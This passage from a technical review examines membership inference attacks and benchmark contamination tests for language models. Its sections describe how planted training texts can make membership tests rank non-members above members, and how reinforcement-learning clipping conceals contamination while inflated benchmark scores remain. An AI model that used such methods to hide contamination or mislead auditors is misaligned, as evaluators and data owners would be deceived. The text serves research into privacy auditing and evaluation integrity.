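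Differential privacy constrains the training instead of the output. Adding or removing any one training item may change the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, usually with a small allowance for exceptions. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore limits every membership test, whatever the interface reveals. In the experiments, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced leakage, and both made the classifiers less accurate. Matching an undefended model's accuracy required an $\varepsilon$ above 100, which permits a factor of more than $10^{43}$ and so provides almost no guarantee. The best compromise between leakage and accuracy combined private training with a model that had already learned general features from other data.

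Training that reduces overfitting can still make some membership tests stronger. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on shifted copies of its training images as well as the originals, its accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The tests based on confidence and boundary distance became weaker, but the test that counted shifted copies became stronger because the model had also learned those copies. How well a perturbation works therefore depends on training choices that developers of closed models seldom disclose.

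### Comparing a text with its near-copies

A text given to a language model has no single correct label to check after each alteration, but a tester can use the model's loss on the text in a similar way. A low loss doesn't prove that the text was in the training data, because short or repetitive sentences have low losses either way. The tester can correct for this with a *reference model*, a second model whose loss on the same text indicates how hard the text is to predict. This works well only if the reference model was trained on very similar data.

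Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, replaced the reference model with near-copies of the text. If the changes are small and natural, a model that never trained on the text should find the original and the copies about equally likely. If the original has a much lower loss than its copies, the model has probably seen it. For $n$ copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n$, the test flags the text $x$ as a member when

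$$\mathcal L(x)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L(\tilde x_i)<\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold below zero.

Suppose a news summary has a loss of 2.10, and five near-copies have losses of 2.62, 2.48, 2.71, 2.55 and 2.64, with a mean of 2.60. The difference is −0.50. A stock phrase has a loss of 1.40, and its near-copies have losses of 1.45, 1.38, 1.42, 1.47 and 1.43, with a mean of 1.43. The difference is −0.03. With $\gamma$ = −0.30, the test flags only the news summary. A test based on loss alone would have ranked the stock phrase as more likely to be a member.

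The comparison depends on the quality of the copies. Mattern and colleagues produced them with BERT, a model that fills in missing words. If a word is hidden completely, BERT can choose a replacement that reverses the meaning, since "bad" fits "The movie was ___" as well as "great" does. They therefore let BERT see a blurred version of the original word, ranked the replacements by how well they fitted, and kept the 100 best copies with one word changed. Changing two or three words per copy roughly halved the share of news articles in the training data that the test caught at a 1% false positive rate.

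Their target was a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset. Separate runs used 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. For each run, they held out an equal number of texts from the same source to serve as non-members. Drawing both groups from one source gives reliable ground truth.

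| Test | AUC: news | AUC: tweets | AUC: Wikipedia | Members caught at 1% false positives (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3.5% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 8.3% |
| Reference model trained on the same kind of data | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 18.9% |

Comparing a text's loss with that of its near-copies works clearly better than using loss alone, but the test still misses more than nine in ten members at a 1% false positive rate. A reference model trained on the right data did far better by most measures, but an outsider could rarely build one for a closed model. The neighbourhood test caught more members at low false positive rates than reference models trained on similar data, though one of those models had a higher AUC on tweets (0.81).

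Private training reduced the share of news members identified at a 1% false positive rate from 8.3% to 1.5%, even with an $\varepsilon$ of 10. The formal guarantee at that setting allows one training example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000, so the practical protection can be much stronger than the guarantee.

The neighbourhood test requires the model's loss on a text that the tester supplies, so it does not work when the model returns only its generated text, even with log-probabilities for the tokens it generates.

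### From fine-tuned to pre-trained models

*Pre-training* is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text and may see each document only once or a few times. A single document is therefore likely to leave a much fainter trace than it would in fine-tuning. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stability under perturbation still reveals membership after pre-training.

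One membership test is based on a method that Tang and colleagues developed for fine-tuned models. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and asks it to continue, then repeats this with three altered versions of the beginning. The alterations swap neighbouring words, replace words, or translate the passage into another language and back. If the continuations stay close to the true ending, the text counts as a likely member of the training data.

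On the open model Pythia-6.9B, the three kinds of alteration gave AUCs of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, which is no better than chance. He and colleagues suggest that members and non-members differ so little in stability that changing a word is too coarse a test to detect the difference. They did not test this explanation with finer changes, which would require access to the model's internals.

The paper's experiments do not support its abstract's claim that the earlier text-only methods are highly effective on fine-tuned models. The three alterations gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.65 on a version of LLaMA-3.2 fine-tuned on medical conversations, and 0.49 to 0.50 on a version of OPT fine-tuned on history texts. This may be partly because He and colleagues averaged the similarity scores, whereas the original method trains a classifier on them. Their results therefore show that this simplified test fails on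 pre-trained models, but are weak evidence that it works well on fine-tuned ones.

Boundary search does not transfer easily to text either. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that text, unlike an image, cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. According to He and colleagues, changing one input token can alter a language model's next token whether or not the text is a member, so the smallest change that alters the output reveals little about membership.

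Their own method, PETAL, does not measure stability at all. It estimates the loss from text alone, in these steps:

1. Submit the text up to a given token and record the first token that the model generates.
2. Use a separate program to score how similar in meaning this token is to the true next token.
3. Repeat for every token in the text.
4. Convert the similarities into estimated log-probabilities, using a straight line fitted on an open *surrogate model* for which the real probabilities are available.
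5. Average the estimates, and flag the text if the average is high.

If the true next word after "We all" is "love" and the model generates "like", PETAL infers that "love" also had a fairly high probability. It makes one query per token of the text and uses only the first token of each response, because an early deviation makes everything after it deviate too. Niu and colleagues' later method also works on one word at a time, but samples many replies for each word.

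On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, PETAL's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.64 on four open models, almost the same as that of a test using the real probabilities. On the two fine-tuned models it reached 0.87 and 0.74. Text-only access therefore reduces performance surprisingly little, though the tests used for comparison are themselves weak on pre-trained models.

The surrogate model complicates the interpretation. PETAL fits a new line for each text, and a line fitted by least squares always passes through the average of its data. The final score is therefore equal to

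$$LL_{\text{sur}}(x)+\beta_x\left(\bar s_{\text{target}}-\bar s_{\text{sur}}\right)$$

where $LL_{\text{sur}}(x)$ is the surrogate's own average log-probability for the text, $\beta_x$ is the slope of the line, and the two $\bar s$ terms are the average similarities for the target and the surrogate. Part of the score would thus be the same whatever the target model had trained on. If the members in a benchmark happen to be easier to predict than the non-members, this part can separate them without any help from the target. Scoring the same texts with $LL_{\text{sur}}(x)$ alone would show how much it contributes.

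### Benchmarks that separate members by date

WikiMIA takes its non-members from passages about events after a model's training ended, and its members from passages about older events. The newer passages mention later years, different politicians and different products, so a test may detect a passage's date instead of whether the model was trained on it.

A classifier that never queries the model can exploit such differences. Suppose 60% of non-members mention a year after 2022 and no members do. A rule that labels a text a non-member if it mentions such a year classifies every member correctly and mislabels 40% of non-members, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) describe this problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes,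 Shumailov and colleagues (2025) cite that paper and work by Meeus and colleagues to argue that this distribution shift undermines earlier reports of AUCs around 0.8.

Results on WikiMIA from He and colleagues hint at the same problem. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so it ranks texts in the same order. Pythia-6.9B's perplexity separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.64. When they subtracted each text's perplexity under GPT-2 XL, whose training data excluded Wikipedia, the AUC fell to 0.50. One would expect this if the members were simply easier to predict. The subtraction is only a rough correction, because perplexities from different models are not on a common scale.

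He and colleagues defend the use of WikiMIA, arguing that distinguishing members from newer non-members has practical value. But a tester who knows when a text was published can already rule out membership for anything newer than the model. A benchmark split by date does not measure how well a test handles the harder case of an older text that the company may or may not have used. A fairer report would include the score of a classifier that does not use the model, and credit the membership test only with its improvement over that score.

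*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called MIMIR to reduce the shift. Its members and non-members come from the training and test portions of the Pile, the public collection on which the Pythia models trained. Hayes and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that many existing tests barely beat random guessing under such controlled conditions. The table gives the AUCs that He and colleagues later obtained on MIMIR for Pythia-6.9B, using passages of at most 32 words.

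| Source of the texts | Perplexity | Neighbourhood comparison | Stability under word substitution | PETAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Hacker News | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| arXiv papers | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| PubMed Central | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
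| GitHub code | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

PETAL averages 0.67 over the seven sources, but only 0.59 without mathematics and code. Every test is close to chance on general web pages. The neighbourhood comparison used only 10 near-copies per text here instead of 100, which probably weakened it. All the tests improved with longer passages.

The high scores for mathematics and code may not come from memorisation alone. On the mathematics problems, perplexity separated the two groups slightly better for the smallest Pythia model (0.91) than for the 6.9-billion-parameter one (0.86). Larger models usually memorise more, so the problems themselves may differ between the two groups. For code, He and colleagues suggest that models' predictions are particularly uncertain on code that was not in their training data.

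### How far stronger tests get

Weak results could mean that the tests are poor or that pre-training leaves little trace to find. Hayes and colleagues tried to tell which, using a test that no outsider could run on a closed model. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of large samples of web text. Because the halves were random, the texts used to train a model did not differ systematically in date or topic from those left out, and the researchers knew which texts were in each half.

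Their test, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some of which trained on the text. With the loss as the response $R$ and membership as the property $H$, LiRA can measure both parts of the ratio $P(R\mid H)/P(R\mid\text{not }H)$ for each text. Suppose the losses average 3.00 for reference models that trained on a text and 3.05 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. A target loss of 2.95 gives a ratio of about 1.5. If the prior probability of membership was 50%, it rises only to about 59%.

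With 128 reference models and one pass through the usual amount of data for each model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady rise or fall as model size increased. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much.

Repeating the training data made a larger difference. For a model with 44 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the data, and 0.744 when they instead made two passes through half as much data. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This fits the strong results on small classifiers and fine-tuned models, and implies that a widely copied text is easier to detect than one that appears on a single page.

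Verdicts on single texts were unstable even when they were better than chance on average. For many members, LiRA's chance of identifying them was close to 50%, and the verdict could change with the order in which the model saw its training data. Half of all the candidates were members. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, so accusing the model of training on all 1,000 would have been wrong for 287 of them.

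Detecting that a text was in the training data is also different from getting the model to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues searched those 1,000 texts for members that the model might write out when given the first 50 tokens. Even the easiest one to reproduce would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

They describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests can achieve. The bound is reasonable for these models but uncertain for commercial ones, which are far larger and are trained on different mixtures of data. The AUC of 0.87 for code in MIMIR is higher than any they found after a single pass, so either membership is much easier to detect in some kinds of text, or the members and non-members in the code benchmark still differ in ways unrelated to training.

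### When only a near-duplicate was in the training data

Even with random halves, it can be unclear whether a text counts as a member. News agencies supply the same article to many websites with small changes, and other sites copy it. A company may have trained on five versions of an article but not on a given newspaper's version. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how membership tests perform in this case.

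They vary whether the exact text was in the training data and whether near-duplicates of it were. Researchers normally set the false positive rate using texts with neither. If a share $\pi$ of the non-members tested do have near-duplicates in the training data, the real false positive rate is

$$(1-\pi)P_{\text{none}}+\pi P_{\text{near}}$$

where $P_{\text{none}}$ and $P_{\text{near}}$ are the shares of non-members flagged without and with near-duplicates in the training data.

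Liu and colleagues measured $P_{\text{near}}$ by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on news articles. They found 200 articles with natural near-duplicates and trained 128 models, randomly including or leaving out each exact article. LiRA, set to a false positive rate of 1%, flagged 99.7% of the left-out articles as members when their near-duplicates were in the training data. If one non-member in ten has such near-duplicates, the actual false positive rate is about 11%.

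The neighbourhood comparison had the same weakness. At a nominal rate of 5%, it flagged 58% of the absent articles with near-duplicates. The cause is mostly shared wording. When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the articles, a loss-based test flagged 10% of the articles.

Removing near-duplicates before training did not prevent false flags. The researchers used a standard cut-off, counting two articles as near-duplicates if they shared at least 80% of their combined five-token sequences. They deleted these near-duplicates and trained again. Articles that were 50% to 70% similar to one still in the training data led to false flags in 92% of cases.

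A tester can instead raise the threshold to allow for near-duplicates. The table shows how often a loss-based test with one threshold for all articles flagged an article before and after this change.

| What was in the training data | Ordinary threshold | Threshold that allows for near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the article nor near-duplicates | 5% | at most 5% |
| Near-duplicates only | 88% | 5% |
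| The article only | 34% | 0% |
| Both | 99% | 17% |

With the ordinary threshold, an absent article with near-duplicates is more likely to be flagged than a member that has none. The higher threshold prevents most false positives but makes the test nearly useless. A better fix would be to train reference models on the near-duplicates, so that the tester can measure what the exact text adds. In a similar experiment on Wikipedia passages, this restored almost perfect detection. But the tester has to find the near-duplicates first. In a controlled trial with eight near-duplicates per text, the false positive rate was still 70% when the tester included one of them, and it approached the intended 5% only when the tester included four.

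Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that testers state whether their claim concerns an exact text or a family of similar texts, and give no verdict on the exact text when they cannot rule out near-duplicates. The weaker claim, that the model trained on something very similar, is much easier to support, and the test for it had an AUC of 0.98 on the news articles. This may be enough for an author who wants to know whether a model has learned from her work, but not for a publisher who has to prove that the company copied from the publisher's own site. The news and Wikipedia experiments used fine-tuned models, so error rates may be lower after ordinary pre-training.

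### Texts planted to mislead the test

Counting near-duplicates as members would remove some of this ambiguity. But *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can add text to the training data can still make the tests fail. An author might plant text online so that a company later appears to have trained on her novel, even though the company's training data contains no copy of it under the agreed definition. Planted text can also hide real membership, and either can happen without the company's knowledge.

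They fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on about 100,000 texts, up to roughly 5% of which they had planted. In one experiment, a text counted as a member if it shared a sequence of seven tokens with anything in the training data. On a dataset of texts containing personal information, the planting had these effects:

| Test | AUC without planted texts | AUC with planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.587 | 0.252 |
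| Comparison with altered copies | 0.600 | 0.274 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 0.647 | 0.089 |

With the planted texts, each test usually ranked non-members above members. Definitions based on similar meaning or on the number of edits between two texts were harder to exploit, but every test in the table still scored below chance on this dataset.

The most accurate test suffered most, and a theorem in the paper helps to explain why. Let $A$ be the average score of members minus the average score of non-members. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that

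$$A_{\text{clean}}+A_{\text{poisoned}}\le\delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they replace. With perfect imitation, $\delta$ is 0, and a test with an advantage of 0.2 on clean data has one of −0.2 or lower on poisoned data. The better a test responds to real training effects, the more an attacker gains by imitating them. The theorem assumes that the attacker can replace every text in the training data that counts as a near neighbour of the target. It gives little information when the imitation is poor.

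Adjusting the definition of a neighbour does not remove the problem. A broader definition makes it harder to create a false member but easier to hide a real one, and a narrower definition does the reverse. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest, but do not test, defining membership by how a particular model responds to training. That definition might fit the tests better, but a court or an author would find it hard to connect with the question of which files the company used.

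All their experiments concern fine-tuning. In pre-training, the planted texts would be a far smaller part of the data, and the attack might need many more of them. For claims about an exact text, Liu and colleagues recommend inspecting the training data, signed lists of its contents or access logs. Such records would also help resolve a dispute over planted texts, but for a closed model, an outsider must get them from the company.

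## Experiments on whole datasets

The creators of a benchmark often need to know only whether a company trained on their dataset, not which items it used. That question is easier to answer because a tester can combine weak evidence from many items. In the earlier example, texts that a model had trained on had an average loss of 3.00 and other texts 3.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. A cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies 40% of single texts. If a tester instead averages the losses of 100 texts that were either all in the training data or all outside it, the standard deviation of that average is 0.01, and the same cut-off is wrong 0.6% of the time.

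Averaging reduces random variation, but it does not remove a bias that all the items share. If the dataset's texts are inherently 0.05 easier to predict than the comparison texts, averaging makes this difference look like strong evidence of training. The tester therefore needs a comparison that holds the difficulty of the items constant.

### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares a dataset with shuffled copies of itself. Creators usually publish a benchmark as a file with its items in a fixed order. A model trained on this file may learn which item follows which, and then give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Shuffling is a perturbation that leaves every item intact, so the difficulty of the items doesn't affect the comparison.

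The test requires the items to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order was equally likely when the creators assembled the dataset:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. A model that never saw such a dataset has no reason to favour the published order. The tester joins the items into one long text $X$, records its log-probability $\log p_\theta(X)$ under the model, and does the same for $m$ random shuffles $X_{\pi_1},\dots,X_{\pi_m}$. The p-value is

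$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\log p_\theta(X)<\log p_\theta(X_{\pi_j})\}}{m+1}$$

If 2 of 99 shuffles have a higher log-probability than the published order, the p-value is 0.03. If none does, it is 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 shuffles. When the items are exchangeable, an uncontaminated model gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever its size or architecture. The neighbourhood comparison for single texts does not guarantee such a limit on false positives.

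The minimum p-value matters when someone tests many models. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) covers 27 model-benchmark pairs. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, a pair should be flagged only if its p-value is 0.00037 or lower. Reaching that value takes at least 2,699 shuffles, and the study used 10,000.

Oren and colleagues also give a version that reaches very small p-values with few shuffles. It divides the dataset into $r$ blocks of neighbouring items, called shards, and shuffles only within each shard. The score of shard $i$ is

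$$s_i=\log p_\theta(S_i)-\text{mean}_\pi\,\log p_\theta(S_{i,\pi})$$

where $S_i$ is the shard in its published order and $S_{i,\pi}$ a shuffled version. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average score $\bar s$ is above zero, using

$$t=\frac{\bar s}{\text{sd}(s)/\sqrt r}$$

Suppose that 50 shards have an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About a third of the shards would favour the shuffled orders, yet $t$ is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003. The guarantee is now only approximate, though it improves as the number of shards grows. The proof also assumes that the creators drew the items independently from one source. In Oren and colleagues' experiments, 10 to 20 shards worked best for datasets of 1,000 items, and using more than about 25 shuffles per shard added little.

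### Benchmarks planted in the training data

To find out how much contamination the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items each, which made up 0.1% of the tokens. They shuffled each set once to ensure that its items were exchangeable, then included between 1 and 100 copies of it in the shuffled order.

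| Copies | Test sets | p-value, shuffling the whole set | p-value, shuffling within shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.00000000002 or lower |
| 50 | 3 | 0.009 | zero to the computer's precision |
| 100 | 1 | 0.009 | zero to the computer's precision |

The test detected all seven sets with at least 10 copies and none of the three with a single copy. In a second experiment with 1, 2, 4 and 7 copies, it first detected some sets at 2 copies, and the threshold for detection was around 4.

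These figures apply to copies in one fixed order. If websites reproduce a benchmark in different orders, or quote a few questions at a time, a model can train on every item many times without learning the published order. A company that fine-tunes a model on benchmark questions will usually shuffle them and train on each one separately, which also teaches the model little about the order. The test is therefore best suited to detecting accidental copying of a whole file.

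### Four public models

Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. One of these, a collection of exams called MMLU, needed special treatment. Only one of the 28 results on the other seven was significant at the 5% level. Mistral-7B had a p-value of 0.001 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Even if all four models were uncontaminated, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one of 28 tests would give a p-value that low. Oren and colleagues treat the result as borderline and do not claim to have proved contamination.

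They think it unlikely that the models saw most of these benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. They base this on the threshold from their planted experiment, which used one model and 20 billion tokens of training text. Later experiments by other researchers found that training on more fresh text weakens the effect of planted copies, so the threshold could be higher for models with much more training data.

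Other researchers have relied on negative results too. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the sharded test to help choose model-benchmark pairs to treat as uncontaminated, and excluded OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA because its p-value was below 0.05. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), none of eight small models gave a significant result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. A model could pass either check even if it had trained on one copy of the test set, or on any number of reworded copies.

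### When an uncontaminated model prefers the published order

Many real benchmarks are not exchangeable. Some number their items, sort them by topic or difficulty, or ask several questions in a row about one passage. A model predicts a question more easily just after another question about the same passage, so it will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it has never seen the benchmark. A tester can avoid this particular problem by shuffling each passage and its questions as a single item, but only after noticing that the questions are linked.

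A more general check is to run the test on a model that cannot have trained on the benchmark. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers, and found nothing significant on the seven benchmarks other than MMLU. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 test files for BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Neither model could have trained on these files, so the files are probably not exchangeable, though some could have been flagged by chance. If the threshold was 5%, the test would flag five or six files on average across the two models even if all 57 were exchangeable.

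After excluding the 14 files, Oren and colleagues combined the p-values of the other 43. The results were 0.014 for LLaMA2, 0.011 for Mistral and 0.362 for Pythia. The LLaMA2 result agrees with its developers' report of mild MMLU contamination. However, the combined values are no longer proof, because the filtering was informal and the files are not independent. Benchmark creators could provide a better solution by shuffling their items before publication and announcing that they had done so.

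Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, show that a positive result can be hard to interpret without such precautions. They applied the sharded test to seven open-weight models and seven multilingual benchmarks, with 5,000 items per benchmark spread evenly over its languages, and counted any p-value below 0.0013 as contamination. The test flagged 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs.

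Contamination on that scale is possible, since these benchmarks were public for years before the models appeared. However, the paper describes no test on a model that could not have seen the benchmarks and does not say how the items from different languages were arranged. If they were grouped by language, shuffling a shard that contains the end of one language and the beginning of the next would mix the two and make the text less predictable for any model. If translations of the same item were adjacent, shuffling would have the same effect by separating them. Some of the benchmarks also have related items within a language, such as XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage.

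Earlier results partly test whether the layout of XNLI and XStoryCloze caused the later flags. A similar but smaller analysis in Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), *MEGAVERSE*, did not flag either benchmark for any of three older models, which the layout should also have affected. But that analysis may have been too weak to detect the effect, so layout could still be the cause. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram also found that the standard and instruction-tuned versions of each model gave the same results, and concluded that contamination happened in pre-training and persisted. The results would also match if any model, contaminated or not, preferred the benchmark's order.

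Like the neighbourhood comparison, the test requires the probability of a text that the tester supplies, which closed models' interfaces rarely return. Estimating it from replies would be impractical. The word-by-word method of Niu and colleagues, with 100 replies per word, would take 130 million queries to score 1,000 items of 50 words in their published order and in 25 shuffled orders.

### How many copies raise a score

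Even a reliable positive result does not show that contamination improved the model's score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set.

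Scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models with 10 copies or fewer, but rose sharply to near the maximum at around 100. The loss on the test problems fell with far fewer copies. A single copy gave almost every model a lower loss than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. They extrapolated this estimate from a curve fitted to small models, so the comparison depends on how accurate the extrapolation is.

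Schaeffer and colleagues note that this may conflict with the weak membership tests that Hayes and colleagues found for pre-trained models. Part of the conflict may arise because one copy can clearly lower the average loss over 5,000 problems while the loss on any one problem remains ambiguous. The models were also small, so even one copy was a noticeable part of their training text.

The same issue makes the figure of 100 copies hard to apply to commercial models. A hundred copies of the test set contain about 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest's. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need more than 140,000 copies to reach 2%. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the share of the training text is not a reliable guide either.

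When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, both the contaminated and uncontaminated models scored almost zero. The contaminated models' gains therefore came from memorised solutions. Models this small can hardly solve competition problems without memorised solutions, so the result does not show whether a more capable model would keep part of its gain on altered problems.

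Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the temperature, which leaves the input unchanged. To reproduce a memorised solution, a model must get every token right. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Lowering the temperature pushes each probability closer to 1. For the largest model trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Overall, accuracy fell by about half for lightly contaminated models and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. A large drop could help to expose memorisation, but outsiders cannot run this comparison on closed models that don't let users set the temperature.

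Contamination can inflate models' scores without changing which model comes first. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) checked its method on 74 versions of Llama 2 with known contamination, including some fine-tuned on paraphrased test items and others only on the legitimate training questions. Among 47 public models, it found that contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts. Someone choosing between models could therefore still find the rankings useful, but a hospital that wants to know how often a model is right could be misled by the inflated scores.

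### Training that conceals contamination

Developers continue to train a model after pre-training, which can weaken both the benefit of contamination and the evidence for it. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, more fresh web text reduced the effect of the planted copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models trained on fewer than 10 copies. It raised the loss for models trained on more copies, apparently because those models lost some of the memorised solutions.

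Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found a more troubling case, in which most detectors became weaker but much of the inflated score remained. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They randomly split the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks into two halves, members and non-members. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the members, with solutions written by a stronger model, along with other training data.

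They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. They used GRPO, which scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. The problems in the main experiment did not include benchmark questions.

Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors before and after this step. An outsider would not have the solutions used in training, so the detectors scored eight responses that the model wrote to each question. Only the neighbourhood comparison used altered copies of a text. The table gives average AUCs for five of the detectors. Its last column covers a separate experiment in which they fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on the benchmark questions as the last step.

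| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | Contamination as the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Probability of the likeliest tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Similarity among responses | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.53 |

The neighbourhood comparison was already at chance before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning did not cause its failure. A likely reason is that the detectors scored the model's own writing. A model tends to give its own sentences a higher probability than altered versions of them, whether or not it trained on the question, so the comparison does not show which questions it trained on.

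The detectors that did work at first became substantially less accurate, but less uniformly than Wang and colleagues claim. They write that the AUC fell for every detector on every benchmark, but LiRA's rose from 0.82 to 0.88 on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. After a longer run of 156 training steps, the detectors that need no reference model performed close to chance.

The model still benefited from having seen the questions. Its average score was 47.2% after contaminated fine-tuning and 38.4% after clean fine-tuning, a difference of 8.8 percentage points. After reinforcement learning on clean problems, the scores were 45.6% and 40.5%, and the difference had shrunk to 5.0 points. Wang and colleagues report a remaining advantage of 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning.

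Wang and colleagues trace the concealment to *clipping*, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that ignores further changes to a token's probability once it has moved too far in one update. Their experiments support this well. The loss-based detector's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.61 with GRPO, but only to 0.73 when they removed clipping. With a second algorithm, the AUC was 0.58 with clipping and 0.74 without it. Four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not conceal the contamination.

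Their theoretical explanation concerns the gap in loss between correct answers to the two groups of questions:

$$G=E_{\text{non-members}}[\ell]-E_{\text{members}}[\ell]$$

Correct answers to unfamiliar questions vary more, and some are very improbable under the model. Clipping reduces the influence of these unusual answers, so training depends more on typical ones. The loss on non-members then falls faster than the loss on members, and $G$ shrinks. The argument assumes a simplified model and reinforcement learning on the benchmark questions themselves, unlike the main experiment. The comparison between training with and without clipping is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

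Contamination as the last step was hard to detect for a different reason. It raised one eight-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the model also became more confident on similar questions outside its training data, so these remained hard to tell apart from the questions it had trained on.

A weak AUC can still be strong evidence about a whole dataset. For the same model, the loss-based detector reached 0.67 on Minerva, a set of about 270 problems. With random halves of that size, chance alone would produce such a value far less than once in 10,000 trials. But an outsider can use this evidence only with a comparable set of questions that the company could not have trained on. Benchmark creators would have such a set if they published a random half of their questions and kept the rest private.

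### Estimating proportions in the training data

Outsiders may also want to know what a dataset contains, for example what share of a hospital's patients had a certain diagnosis. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, built a benchmark called PropInfer for this task. They fine-tuned three open models on conversations between patients and doctors in which they knew the true proportions. The quantity to estimate is

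$$r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i,y_i)$$

where $P$ is 1 if conversation $i$, with the patient's text $x_i$ and the doctor's reply $y_i$, has the property, and 0 otherwise.

The simpler method samples 2,000 continuations of each of three fixed prompts, such as an opening in which a patient says they have a medical question. Another model labels each continuation, and the estimate is the share that have the property. Because the method doesn't perturb the input, the continuations vary only through the randomness of the output.

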